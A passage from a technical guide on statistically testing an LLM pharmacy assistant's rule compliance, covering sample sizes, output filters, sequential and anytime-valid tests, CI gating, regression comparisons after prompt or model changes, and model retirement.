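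The forecasts can fail for several reasons. With only ten values, a slightly different test set can give a different line, and a small set may not reach the part of the tail where the formula holds. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, which may not be true if users adapt their questions to what works.

A more basic problem for rule C is that most of the experiments used the exact probability of a particular text, which the chain can't obtain from every supplier. It would have to estimate each scenario's rate by running it repeatedly, as Jones and colleagues did in a smaller experiment. If the assistant is exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000, running 1,000 scenarios 100 times each will produce only about ten violations. Ten is barely enough to fit the line, and the runs number more than three times those in the direct test. The worst scenario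 also matters less to the chain than the total number of violations, which can be high even when every scenario has a low rate.

### Adding a filter

A team that has only a commercial interface can enforce part of rule C with an ordinary program. Littlewood and Strigini recommended putting safety functions into simple, separate subsystems, or designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on extremely reliable software. They cited guidelines for British nuclear power under which assessors could never assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

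The pharmacy's program could filter out any reply that contains an amount or a frequency in a conversation about a listed drug. The filter is deterministic, meaning the same text always produces the same result, so the chain can test it separately on a collection of known violations. Suppose the assistant states no dose in 368 prescription trials, and the filter catches all 368 violations in the collection. The assistant's violation rate and the filter's miss rate then each have an upper bound of 1% at 97.5% confidence, so both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. Multiplying them gives 1 in 10,000, the limit for rule C, with 736 tests instead of 29,956.

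This shortcut is valid only if the two failures are independent. If *A* means that the assistant gives a dose and *B* means that the filter would miss a dose in that conversation, then

$$\Pr(A\text{ and }B)=\Pr(A)\,\Pr(B\mid A)$$

The last term is the filter's miss rate in conversations where the assistant has given a dose. It equals the overall miss rate, Pr(*B*), only if the filter is no more likely to fail in those conversations than in others.

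At the pharmacy, the filter is probably more likely to fail in the conversations where the assistant fails. Suppose that in 2% of prescription conversations the customer suggests a dose and asks the assistant to confirm it. The assistant wrongly says "Yes" half the time, and the filter would miss half of such replies. Neither fails in any other conversation. Each has an overall failure rate of 1%, but both fail in 0.5 × 0.5 × 2% = 0.5% of conversations, which is fifty times the 0.01% found by multiplying the overall rates.

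Littlewood and Strigini describe the same effect in programs that separate teams write for the same task. Some inputs are hard for every team, so the programs tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 such programs on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. Testing can't easily rule out this dependence either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures are 1,000 times as common as independence would predict, yet a test lasting 100 years would probably not show one.

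Testers don't have to assume the failures are independent if they test the filter on violations that the real assistant has produced, which measures Pr(*B* | *A*) directly. These violations are scarce, and those from a weakened prompt may be more blatant and easier to catch. If testers have only the two separate results and no evidence about how the failures are related, they can conclude only that the combined failure rate is below 1%.

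### Removing the task or narrowing the claim

A stricter design removes the assistant's ability to state a dose. A program looks for listed drugs in the customer's messages, and once it finds one, the assistant can only choose among replies that pharmacists wrote in advance. The pharmacists can read every reply, and the chain can run the program on every name on the list. The remaining risk is that the program misses a drug because the customer misspells its name or calls it something like "my little white heart pills". Disconnecting the order system would help less. The assistant could no longer read back labels, but it could still state many common doses learned in training.

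The program could instead pass the customer to a pharmacist. Doing this for all 20,000 prescription conversations a month, at three minutes each, would take 1,000 hours of pharmacists' time. Passing on only questions about how to take a medicine would take 150 hours. In the earlier example, where the assistant gave a dose in 2% of prescription conversations, passing on only those questions would prevent three-quarters of the 400 violations a month, but the remaining 100 would still be fifty times what the board accepts.

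If the chain keeps the assistant on these conversations without enough evidence that it meets the limit, it should tell the board. Suppose none of 2,995 prescription trials contained a dose. The chain can report that result and say that the violation rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence, which still allows up to 20 violations in an ordinary month. Littlewood and Strigini accept that an organisation may set a less strict requirement, especially early in a system's life, provided it openly treats this as a decision about acceptable risk.

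The board could also keep its limit of two violations a month and give the assistant fewer conversations. With an upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate, the assistant could handle 2,000 randomly chosen prescription conversations a month, a tenth of the total, while pharmacists took the rest. If the same version went on to complete 29,956 clean trials, it could handle all 20,000.

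## Running the test in continuous integration

The full test of rule C takes 29,956 conversations, so the chain cannot run it every time somebody edits a sentence of the prompt. It can run cheap checks on every change, a larger set of trials each night, and the full test only before a release. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) recommends a similar division, with economical tests for everyday changes and a larger fixed-size test before release. The table assigns the pharmacy's rules to these stages, with costs based on 5p a trial.

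| Stage | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change, after exact checks | 20 trials | 20 trials | 20 trials | £3 |
| Every night | 313 trials | 300 trials | 300 trials | £46 |
| Before release | 313 trials | about 8,300 trials, in two tests | 29,956 trials | £1,930 |

The exact checks need no statistics. A program confirms that the prompt still contains all three rules, that the model version and settings match the claim, and that the dose filter still catches every violation in its collection. These checks use almost no resources and detect a deleted rule or a wrong model name within seconds, but they don't test how the assistant behaves.

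The 60 trials that follow can catch a gross mistake. If the wording "You are Maya, part of our pharmacy team" makes the assistant claim to be human in half of the conversations where a customer asks, the 20 trials for rule B will almost certainly reveal it. If the rate is 5%, the chance of detection is 64%, and at the 0.1% limit it is only 2%.

The nightly 300 trials would almost certainly catch the 5% rate, but if the true rate were at the limit, they would find a violation only 26% of the time. For rule A, 313 trials are enough to test the full claim, with two violations allowed. A failed nightly run doesn't show which of the day's changes caused the problem. To find it, developers can test the version from the middle of the day and keep halving the interval, although a rare violation may not appear in every bad version they try. Ten clean nights of 300 trials count as 3,000 trials only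 if the configuration stayed the same throughout.

Only the release test can support the claims for rules B and C, and it covers only the configuration that the chain tested. If somebody corrects the prompt afterwards, the chain has to run the test again.

The 5p per conversation is a working estimate. In Bhardwaj's experiments in early 2026, a trial cost on average $0.0009 with GPT-5.2, $0.0018 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $0.0033 with Mistral-Large-3, but the exchanges were short, averaging 112 to 561 tokens. At those prices, twelve replies would cost 1 to 4 cents. The chain must also pay for the simulated customer, the grader and the growing history that the model rereads before each reply, so 5p seems reasonable. Agents that carry out long tasks cost far more. Bhardwaj puts a complex run at $5 to $15, and at $5 the release test for rule C would cost about $150,000.

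### Pass, fail and inconclusive

In addition to the pass and fail of a conventional test, a statistical test needs an inconclusive verdict for results that are consistent with both an acceptable and an unacceptable violation rate. In Bhardwaj's scheme, restated here in terms of violation rates, a version passes if its whole confidence interval is below the limit and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

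In the 313 trials for rule A, a version passes with two violations or fewer, because the upper bound on its violation rate is then below 2%. It fails with 12 or more, because even the lower bound (the lowest rate compatible with the results at 95% confidence) is then above 2%. A result of three to 11 violations is inconclusive. That range is wide, but a gate with only two verdicts would either fail a version with three violations just as it fails one with 30, or pass some versions without enough evidence that their rate is below 2%.

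Bhardwaj's gate sends inconclusive results to a person, since a team may be willing to accept them with human oversight. This suits rule A but would create a loophole for rule C. Five clean trials are always inconclusive, so a hurried team could run only five and ask the reviewer to approve the release. The chain should decide in advance what an inconclusive result means for each rule. For rule C, it should keep the old version in service until more trials give a conclusive result.

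The test software has to report an inconclusive result separately from a pass or a fail. Continuous integration systems normally treat an exit code of 0 as success and any other code as failure. AgentAssay returns 0 for a pass, 1 for a fail and 2 for an inconclusive result, and developers can configure their system to treat 2 as a warning.

### Habits that break the statistics

Developers often rerun a failed test until it passes, because in conventional software a failure may only mean that the network was slow. But if a bad version has a 5% chance of passing on one try, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. Some tools automate these retries. *llm-flaky*, a Python package on PyPI, by default passes a test if at least four out of five runs succeed. An assistant that broke a rule in 10% of runs would pass such a test 92% of the time.

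The remedy is to count every graded trial. After a failure, more trials may be added to the old results if the plan allows for continuing, but they may not replace them. The chain can repeat a trial that broke down before producing a conversation to grade, for example because the supplier's server stopped responding. pytest-probability's *Reference*, the manual for an extension to PyTest, separates such errors from wrong answers. The chain should still report how many trials it repeated, since breakdowns may be more common in long conversations, where the assistant is also more likely to have drifted.

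Ten versions that differ only by a comma also count as ten tries. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, for programs that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts. They divide one error allowance among all the rounds, so the chance of any wrong verdict stays below a chosen level. The chain could allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first attempt at a release, 1.25% on the second and 0.625% on the third, halving each time so that the total never exceeds 5%. With no violations allowed, rule B would then need 3,688, 4,380 and 5,073 trials, and about 693 more for each further attempt.

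Running many checks causes the opposite problem of blocking good versions. Twenty independent checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, block a good version 64% of the time. The grader imagined earlier, which wrongly flags 5% of good conversations, would block good versions at the same rate if it graded 20 rule A trials on every change and no person reviewed its flags.

AgentAssay uses the Holm correction when it runs many checks. For each check, it calculates a p-value, the chance of a result at least this bad if nothing were wrong. With 20 checks, it compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next smallest with 5%/19, and so on, raising an alarm for each until one exceeds its threshold. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm across all the checks at or below 5%.

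Release claims need a different remedy, because a version must pass the test for every claim. Adding claims does not raise the 5% chance of releasing a version that exceeds one limit, since that version must still pass the test of that limit. But it does make a good version more likely to fail. Suppose a version's violation rate is a tenth of the limit on each of 20 claims like rule B. It passes all 20 tests only 18% of the time if each test allows one violation in 4,742 trials, but 98% of the time if each allows five in 10,511. The chain therefore needs more trials per claim, or fewer claims.

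Tuning the prompt on the test scenarios does more damage than either habit, because no correction can make the result valid. Suppose the assistant breaks a rule in 1% of the situations customers bring. A set of 300 scenarios will contain about three of these. A developer reads the three transcripts, adds a sentence to the prompt for each, and reruns the set with no failures. That would normally put the upper bound on the failure rate at 1%, but the new sentences may not have fixed the other situations in which the assistant fails, and the next 300 scenarios could contain three more.

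The chain therefore needs two sets of scenarios. Developers can read and rerun the open set as often as they like, while the chain keeps a sealed set for the release test. Wang and colleagues likewise checked their accepted prompts on fresh tasks. Once developers have read a transcript from the sealed set, that scenario moves to the open set and a new one replaces it. Each replacement costs £2, far more than a run, so there will be pressure to skip replacements.

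The open set is a good place for past failures. In pytest-probability's *Benchmark-driven development*, a support assistant sends the message "my card was charged twice" to the wrong department. A single retry succeeds, but the assistant gets it right in only six of ten runs. With a revised prompt, it gets all ten right, and the message stays in the set as a permanent test. Ten correct runs are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 26% on that message.

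### Wald's sequential test

A sequential test checks the results after every trial and stops when the evidence is strong enough. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the best-known one, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. It compares two violation rates. For rule B, the chain could call a version of the assistant good at 0.01% and bad at 0.1%, and accept a 5% chance each of failing a good version and passing a bad one.

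After *n* trials with *v* violations, the test calculates how much better the bad rate explains the results than the good rate, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\Lambda_n=v\ln\frac{0.001}{0.0001}+(n-v)\ln\frac{0.999}{0.9999}$$

The score starts at zero. Each violation adds 2.303, because violations are ten times as likely at the bad rate as at the good rate. Each clean trial subtracts 0.0009, because clean trials are slightly more likely at the good rate. The version fails if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.944, and passes if it falls to −2.944. Testing continues while the score is between these limits.

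If every trial is clean, the score reaches −2.944 after 3,270 trials. One violation adds 2.303 to the score, which is less than the 2.944 needed to fail the version, but offsetting it takes about 2,560 more clean trials. A second violation fails the version if it comes early enough.

| Violations so far | Fails if the latest came by trial | Passes at trial, if no more occur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,270 |
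| 1 | cannot fail yet | 5,828 |
| 2 | 1,846 | 8,386 |
| 3 | 4,404 | 10,944 |

The closest fixed plan allows two violations in 6,294 trials. The two tests make almost the same decisions, but Wald's usually makes them sooner.

| True violation rate | Passes Wald's test | Average trials | Passes the fixed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 98% | 4,160 | 97% |
| 0.04% | 54% | 5,300 | 54% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2,480 | 5% |

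The test saves trials mainly on bad versions. At the bad rate, it needs 61% fewer trials than the full fixed plan, and a version that breaks the rule in 5% of trials fails after about 40 trials on average, which costs £2. A fixed test can also make part of this saving by stopping at its third violation. On a good version, the test saves 34% on average. Even a flawless version needs 3,270 trials, slightly more than the 2,995 in the plan that allows no violations.

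The two error rates apply only when the true failure rate is 0.01% or 0.1%. At 0.04%, a pass and a fail are about equally likely, and the test takes longest. The pipeline should therefore set a maximum number of trials and call any unfinished test inconclusive. With a maximum of 8,400 trials, about 2% of tests would be inconclusive at a true rate of 0.01% or 0.1%, and one in seven at 0.04%. Rule C's test compares 0.001% with 0.01%, so all the trial numbers are about ten times as large.

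The trials must run in random order. If the easy scenarios ran first, the score could fall to −2.944 before any difficult ones ran. Spacing out each case's runs also helps. pytest-probability's *Running suites* describes an option that runs every case once before starting the second round, so a brief fault at the supplier doesn't affect all the runs of one case.

### Looking at the results at any time

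Wald's test remains valid when results are checked continually, but an ordinary upper bound does not. If the chain checks rule B at the end of each of the first four fixed plans (2,995 to about 7,750 trials), an assistant exactly at the limit passes 11% of the time instead of 5%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that a tester who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to get a false positive eventually.

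E-values avoid this by treating evidence as winnings from a bet. The chain starts with an imaginary £1 and bets that the violation rate for rule B is below the limit. After *n* trials with *v* violations, it has

$$E_n=\left(\frac{0.9999}{0.999}\right)^{n-v}\left(\frac{0.0001}{0.001}\right)^{v}$$

Each clean trial raises the money by 0.09%, and each violation cuts it to a tenth. If the assistant is exactly at the limit, the average gain is zero, and if it is worse, the chain loses money on average. In both cases, Ville's inequality guarantees that the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20. If the chain does reach £20, it can therefore pass the version at 95% confidence, no matter when that happens or why testing continued.

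A clean run reaches £20 after 3,327 trials. This is almost the same as passing Wald's test, where the equivalent threshold is £19, so a bad version passes that test slightly more than 5% of the time. In practice, betting gives the chain more freedom than Wald's test. The chain can check the result every morning, stop when the money for testing runs out, or resume a month later when it has more. It cannot discard a loss and start again with a new £1, and a new version of the prompt needs a new bet.

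A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. It gives an interval after every trial, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. Some recent methods use confidence sequences while choosing the most informative questions as they go. *CELEUS* (2026) also uses a second model's guesses about ungraded answers, and it reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded samples than other methods. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used the records of earlier models to choose questions, but found that picking them at random sometimes worked better.

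*CELEUS* works from a fixed pool of questions, so its claims about cases outside the pool need an added margin. For a pool of *N* questions and an error allowance α₂, the margin is √(ln(2/α₂)/(2*N*)). With 30,000 scenarios and an allowance of 2.5%, the margin is 0.85 percentage points, more than eight times the limit for rule B. The method could help with rule A, but for rare violations it is better to draw new scenarios at random and use the simple bet.

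Wang and colleagues' software, BranchCert, also uses a fixed set of tasks. It compares several edited prompts with the current one and either accepts one of them, reports that none is better, or returns "undecided". In six recorded series in which Qwen 3.5-9B rewrote its own system prompt, BranchCert reached a decision in every round, using on average 19.4% of the possible scores, and made no wrong decisions. Its guarantee covers only the tasks in the set, which is another reason to keep fresh tasks.

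Zhou and colleagues' own method is for auditors who search for failures, choosing each case based on the last. It can sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. A failed audit shows that the system handles some group of cases badly, but a pass shows only that this auditor's strategy did not find such a group, unless the strategy would eventually find any that exists. The pharmacists could use this method to search for weak spots, but because they would deliberately choose difficult conversations, the results could not support a claim about the average violation rate.

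### Bayesian stopping

A Bayesian test can stop when the posterior distribution is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, free software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops repeating a question, or testing a whole group of questions, once the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the prior and the results. Pilditch ran nine evaluations of about 2,000 trials each to the end and recorded where the software would have stopped. Stopping there would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

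The width in those tests was five percentage points, far too coarse for the pharmacy. When the measured rate is below 1%, the software by default multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop. None of the nine evaluations was in that range, though Pilditch tested the safeguard separately. With a uniform prior, even this stricter rule would stop after roughly 420 clean trials, when the upper bound was still about 1%, ten times the limit for rule B. A narrow interval is useful for reporting a score, but a gate has to show whether the rate is above or below the limit.

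The chain could instead stop as soon as it was 95% sure that the rate was below the limit. That probability depends only on the prior and the results so far, so frequent checking does not invalidate it, but it does change how often a bad version passes. With a uniform prior, an assistant at the limit would again pass about 11% of the time after the same four checks. Someone who trusts the prior may not mind, since it already reflects how common such assistants are. A board that has promised to let bad versions through at most 5% of the time should use an e-value or Wald's test.

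A test can also combine the two approaches. *Testing SLO-type properties with the confidence sequence method* (2018), which predates today's language models, tests service-level objectives, which are promises such as "true 98% of the time". It reports a credible interval but uses a separate stopping rule that limits false positives however long the test runs.

### AgentAssay and other tools

AgentAssay combines several of these methods in one package, including the three verdicts, Wald's test, the Holm correction and a release gate. Bhardwaj tried it on five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3, Llama-4-Maverick and Phi-4) in online shopping, customer support and programming. The experiments took 7,605 trials and cost $227. Bhardwaj used 5,250 of the trials to measure how much the models' behaviour varied, and the rest to compare ways of checking for a regression (a loss of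 quality after a change).

| Method | Average new trials | Reported power |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 100 | 0% |
| Wald's test | 22 | 0% |
| Wald's test with fingerprints | 20 | 86% |
| All methods, including stored records | 0 | 94% |

A fingerprint is a list of 14 numbers that record features of a run, such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and how long its answer was. A statistical test compares the average fingerprints of two sets of runs, so it can detect a change even when every run succeeds.

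The power figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Bhardwaj did not introduce any regressions, and the agents succeeded in every trial, so the pass-or-fail methods had nothing to detect. Their 0% therefore does not measure how well they would catch a real decline. The 86% is also hard to interpret, because without known changes we cannot tell correct detections from false alarms. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberate regressions are in preparation.

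The 78% saving from Wald's test has a similar explanation. Every trial succeeded, so the test always stopped after 22 trials instead of 100. The last row involves no new trials because the software analysed stored records, which cannot show how a new version behaves. Bhardwaj accepts that testing a new version always has some cost.

For routine use, Bhardwaj suggests at most 30 trials per scenario, enough to detect a drop of 15 percentage points or more in the success rate. That would suit the pharmacy's checks on every change. Staff could also use fingerprints to find conversations worth reading, for example when replies suddenly become much shorter, although a shorter reply is not in itself a violation.

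Simpler tools repeat a test and count the successes. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, say that general test frameworks such as PyTest lack built-in support for outputs that vary, and call for assertions about results over repeated runs. Several small projects now offer such assertions.

PUnit extends JUnit 5, a standard framework for testing Java programs. Karakun's *Testing non-deterministic systems with confidence* gives an example in which a greeting service runs 100 times and must meet a pass rate of 95%. Before relying on a tool like this, a team should find out whether it compares the limit with a confidence bound or with the observed rate. If it used the observed rate, a service whose true violation rate is exactly at the 5% limit would pass 62% of the time. PUnit is also changing quickly (MVN Repository lists version 0.4.0 in March 2026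 and 0.8.99 in May), so a team should record which version it used.

pytest-probability runs each case a chosen number of times and reports the fraction that passed, along with the cost. It has no tolerance for failure of its own, so one failed run makes the whole session fail. Users who want a softer gate must write it themselves from the tool's output, and pytest-probability's *JSON report* gives an example that requires an overall pass rate of 80%. This is a limit on the observed rate, with no allowance for chance.

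pytest-repeated offers a simple threshold, a frequentist test or a Bayesian one. Its introductory example uses the threshold and requires 19 successes in 20 runs, which an assistant with a 10% violation rate would achieve 39% of the time. The pharmacy could use any of these tools to run its trials and collect the results, but it would have to supply the limits, the sealed scenarios and the stopping rule itself.

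## Testing after a prompt or model change

When the chain changes the prompt or the model, it needs to know whether the new version meets the limit and whether it is worse than the old one. Suppose the old version breaks rule A in 0.4% of conversations and the new one in 1.6%. The new version is below the 2% limit, but it would treat 2,400 more customers a month badly. If the rates were 5% and 3%, the new version would be better than the old one but still over the limit.

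### Why "no significant difference" proves little

A change can do harm even when a test finds no significant difference between the old and new versions, though teams often conclude otherwise. Suppose that, in 150 trials each, the old version breaks rule A once and the new version breaks it four times. If the two were equally good, the new version would still get at least four of the five violations 19% of the time, so the difference is not significant. But the results are also compatible with the new version's violation rate being more than four percentage points higher. A team that wanted its change approved could make a significant result almost impossible by running only five trials.

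The size of a comparison should therefore depend on its power, the chance that it detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. For 80% power and a one-sided 5% error, the number of independent trials per version is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\big[p_o(1-p_o)+p_n(1-p_n)\big]}{(p_n-p_o)^2}$$

where *p*ₒ and *p*ₙ are the old and new violation rates. The table shows what it takes to detect a doubling.

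| Rule | Old rate | New rate | Trials per version | Cost of both at 5p a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | about 900 | £90 |
| B | 0.1% | 0.2% | about 18,500 | £1,850 |
| C, prescription conversations | 0.01% | 0.02% | about 185,000 | £18,500 |

With 300 trials per version, a test for rule A would miss the doubling 58% of the time.

### Setting a margin

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the new version is worse by at least a margin *M*, and passes the version only if the results rule that out. The chain calculates an upper bound on the difference between the rates:

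$$u=\hat p_n-\hat p_o+1.645\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_n(1-\hat p_n)+\hat p_o(1-\hat p_o)}{n}}$$

The new version passes if *u* is below *M*. Running too few trials now makes a pass less likely, because the bound is wider.

Suppose the board would tolerate up to 2,000 extra violations of rule A a month, a margin of one percentage point. The old version breaks the rule in 12 of 1,250 trials and the new one in 15 of 1,250. The difference is 0.24 points and its upper bound is 0.92 points, which is below the margin, so the new version passes. If both versions really break the rule 1% of the time, about 1,220 trials of each give 80% power. Halving the margin would quadruple the number of trials needed.

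The chain has to choose the margin before the test, as it does the limit. It should also compare each new version with the last one the board approved, not just the previous one, because a series of small losses could each pass the test and add up to a large one.

A margin of zero can reject a replacement that is as good as the old model. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how their company replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a question-answering service with 5.3 million chats a month. They dropped any candidate whose 90% interval for the change in correctness, adjusted for grading errors, included a loss on either of two test sets. Nova Lite scored 0.7 and 2.4 points higher than the old model, but they dropped it because its intervals extended down to losses of 4.75 and 1.88 points. With a margin of five points, it would have passed this check. Under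 the zero-margin rule, a replacement exactly as good as the old model would pass on a given test set only about 5% of the time. The company could accept this because it had about a dozen candidates, but a company with only one possible replacement would usually reject it even if it were just as good as the old model.

The upper-bound formula is unreliable for rules B and C because violations are so rare, but the limit test already restricts how much worse the new version can be. If the new version's violation rate for rule B is below 0.1%, it cannot be more than 0.1 percentage points above the old rate, whatever the old rate was.

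### Running both versions on the same scenarios

Some scenarios are hard for any version, so if the old and new versions are tested on different scenarios, one may get more of the hard ones by chance. Running both versions on the same scenarios, called pairing, removes much of this variation.

Suppose the old version breaks rule A in 2% of scenarios and the new one in 4%, with one run each. In 1.5% of scenarios both break it, in 0.5% only the old one does, and in 2.5% only the new one does. Scenarios in which both versions behave the same way say nothing about which is worse. If *b* is the share in which only the new version breaks the rule and *c* the share in which only the old one does, the required number of scenarios is about

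$$N=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,\big[b+c-(b-c)^2\big]}{(b-c)^2}$$

This gives about 460 scenarios, compared with 900 without pairing. If the versions' violations were unrelated, pairing would save almost nothing.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calculates how much pairing helps on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing, two models with scores near 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points for the result to be significant. With pairing, they need to differ by only 8 points, and averaging each model's results over repeated runs as well lowers this to between 2 and 4.

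The old and new versions' results are paired by scenario, not by individual run. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to statistical reporting, notes that whole runs are paired only if the experiment deliberately links them. The third run of the old version has no connection with the third run of the new one, so the chain should average each version's runs of a scenario before subtracting one average from the other. The simulated customer will also respond differently to different replies, so only the opening message and the customer's instructions stay the same.

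The standard test for paired yes-or-no results is McNemar's test, which uses only the scenarios where the two versions' results differ. The test has several forms, which can lead to different conclusions. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), one close comparison between models was significant under the approximate form (p = 0.049) but not under the exact form (p = 0.054). The chain should therefore state in its plan which form it will use.

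### Scenarios that get worse while the average improves

An average score can rise even when the new version is worse at something important. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured how often this happens by giving GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 public test items, 50 times each. They kept every setting the same except the model's name.

An item counted as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was significant under Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely so uneven a split between the two models would be by chance. Because there were hundreds of tests, the Benjamini–Hochberg method was used to limit the expected share of false alarms among the significant items to 5%. An item counted as practically equivalent if the 95% interval for its change lay entirely within 20 points of zero,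 and as inconclusive otherwise.

To check the whole procedure, they pooled each item's 100 results from two models, shuffled the model labels and classified the items again. Any change that remained had to be due to chance. They repeated this 1,000 times for each comparison, and at least 95% of the shuffles produced no reliably changed items, while the real data produced many.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
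|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Mathematics | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
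| | Following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

These percentages probably overstate how much would change in an ordinary product, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models scored neither very high nor very low. They also tested the models one after another over two weeks, so a change in the supplier's systems during that time could explain some of the differences.

The 3.9-point drop in instruction following from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol was measured with a strict grader, which required exact compliance. With a loose grader, which forgave differences in surface formatting, the drop was 0.04 points. A person reading the replies might not notice a change in formatting, but it might affect a program that processes them. If a new model writes "twenty milligrams" where the old one wrote "20 mg", the pharmacy's dose filter could start missing doses, so the chain has to test the filter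 on the new model's wording.

With one run per item on each model instead of 50, Xu and Wu's procedure found none of the 457 reliable changes, because two single yes-or-no results can never differ significantly. Still, of the 175 items that went from right to wrong in single runs, 87 were among the 202 that had reliably worsened. The pharmacy can therefore save runs by testing each scenario once, then repeating only the suspicious ones many times.

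Even Xu and Wu's full procedure is too coarse for rule C. If the old version never gave a dose in 50 runs of a scenario and the new one gave a dose in two, they would class the scenario as practically equivalent. But if one prescription conversation in 100 resembled that scenario, a 4% violation rate there would by itself put the assistant at four times the limit. The chain should therefore test rule C separately and never let better results elsewhere offset a failure. It should also block a release if a confirmed dose appears in any scenario that the old version handled safely, even if the average improves.

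### The Claude Code prompt change of April 2026

A single line in a prompt can do harm that a company's usual tests miss. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. The same day, the company added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming agent, to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression in the evaluations the company ran.

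Users were already complaining about Claude Code, partly because of two earlier changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made the agent keep discarding its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The three changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first.

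While investigating, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

The postmortem does not give the number of trials, so it's hard to tell whether the original evaluations covered the wrong tasks or were too small. If the success rate fell from 70% to 67%, an unpaired comparison would need about 3,000 trials per version to detect the drop with 80% power. The drop could also be a false alarm from running many evaluations, though finding it in two models makes that less likely. As with the GPT-4o update a year earlier, good results on the usual tests had made the company too confident.

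Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and still tests the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and applies instructions meant for one model only to that model. Changes that might reduce the agent's intelligence get a longer trial period and a gradual release. More of its staff will use the public version, because some had been using a different one.

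The pharmacy could easily make a similar mistake. An instruction to keep replies under 40 words might lead the assistant to save words by not acknowledging a customer's pain, which would break rule A. A test of rule C alone would not detect this. The pharmacy therefore needs to test all three rules after every prompt change, including the rules that the change does not mention.

### When the supplier retires a model

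Suppliers usually let developers specify a fixed version of a model so that planned upgrades don't arrive unexpectedly, but they eventually retire these versions. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Claude Opus 4.5 got exactly 60 days, from the announcement on 23 November 2026 to retirement on 22 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. However, its schedule gives GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Developers can automate checks for shutdown dates through OpenAI's interface.

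Test tools can also be discontinued. OpenAI scheduled its evaluation service to close on 30 November 2026 and told users to move to Promptfoo, so the pharmacy should keep its scenarios, transcripts and grades in its own files.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied changes to open-source applications on GitHub that replaced a retired model. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, though some of the applications may no longer have been in use. About 8% of genuine migrations involved a silent failure, in which the software hid the error. For example, one program for identifying breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Only 4.5% of the developers' notes mentioned an evaluation or a regression test, although some developers may have tested without recording it.

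A team that moves to a new model must also decide whether to keep its prompt. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.6 Sol* advises developers to edit a working prompt only where tests show a specific problem, and to add new features separately to measure their effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back* reports that OpenAI had recommended starting afresh for GPT-5.5. Casey and colleagues tried five adapted prompts on one of their chosen replacements, and none was clearly better than the original on both test sets. The pharmacy should first test the new model with the old prompt, then test any new prompt separately. If it changed both at once and the results got worse, it would not know which to fix.

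### Changes nobody announces

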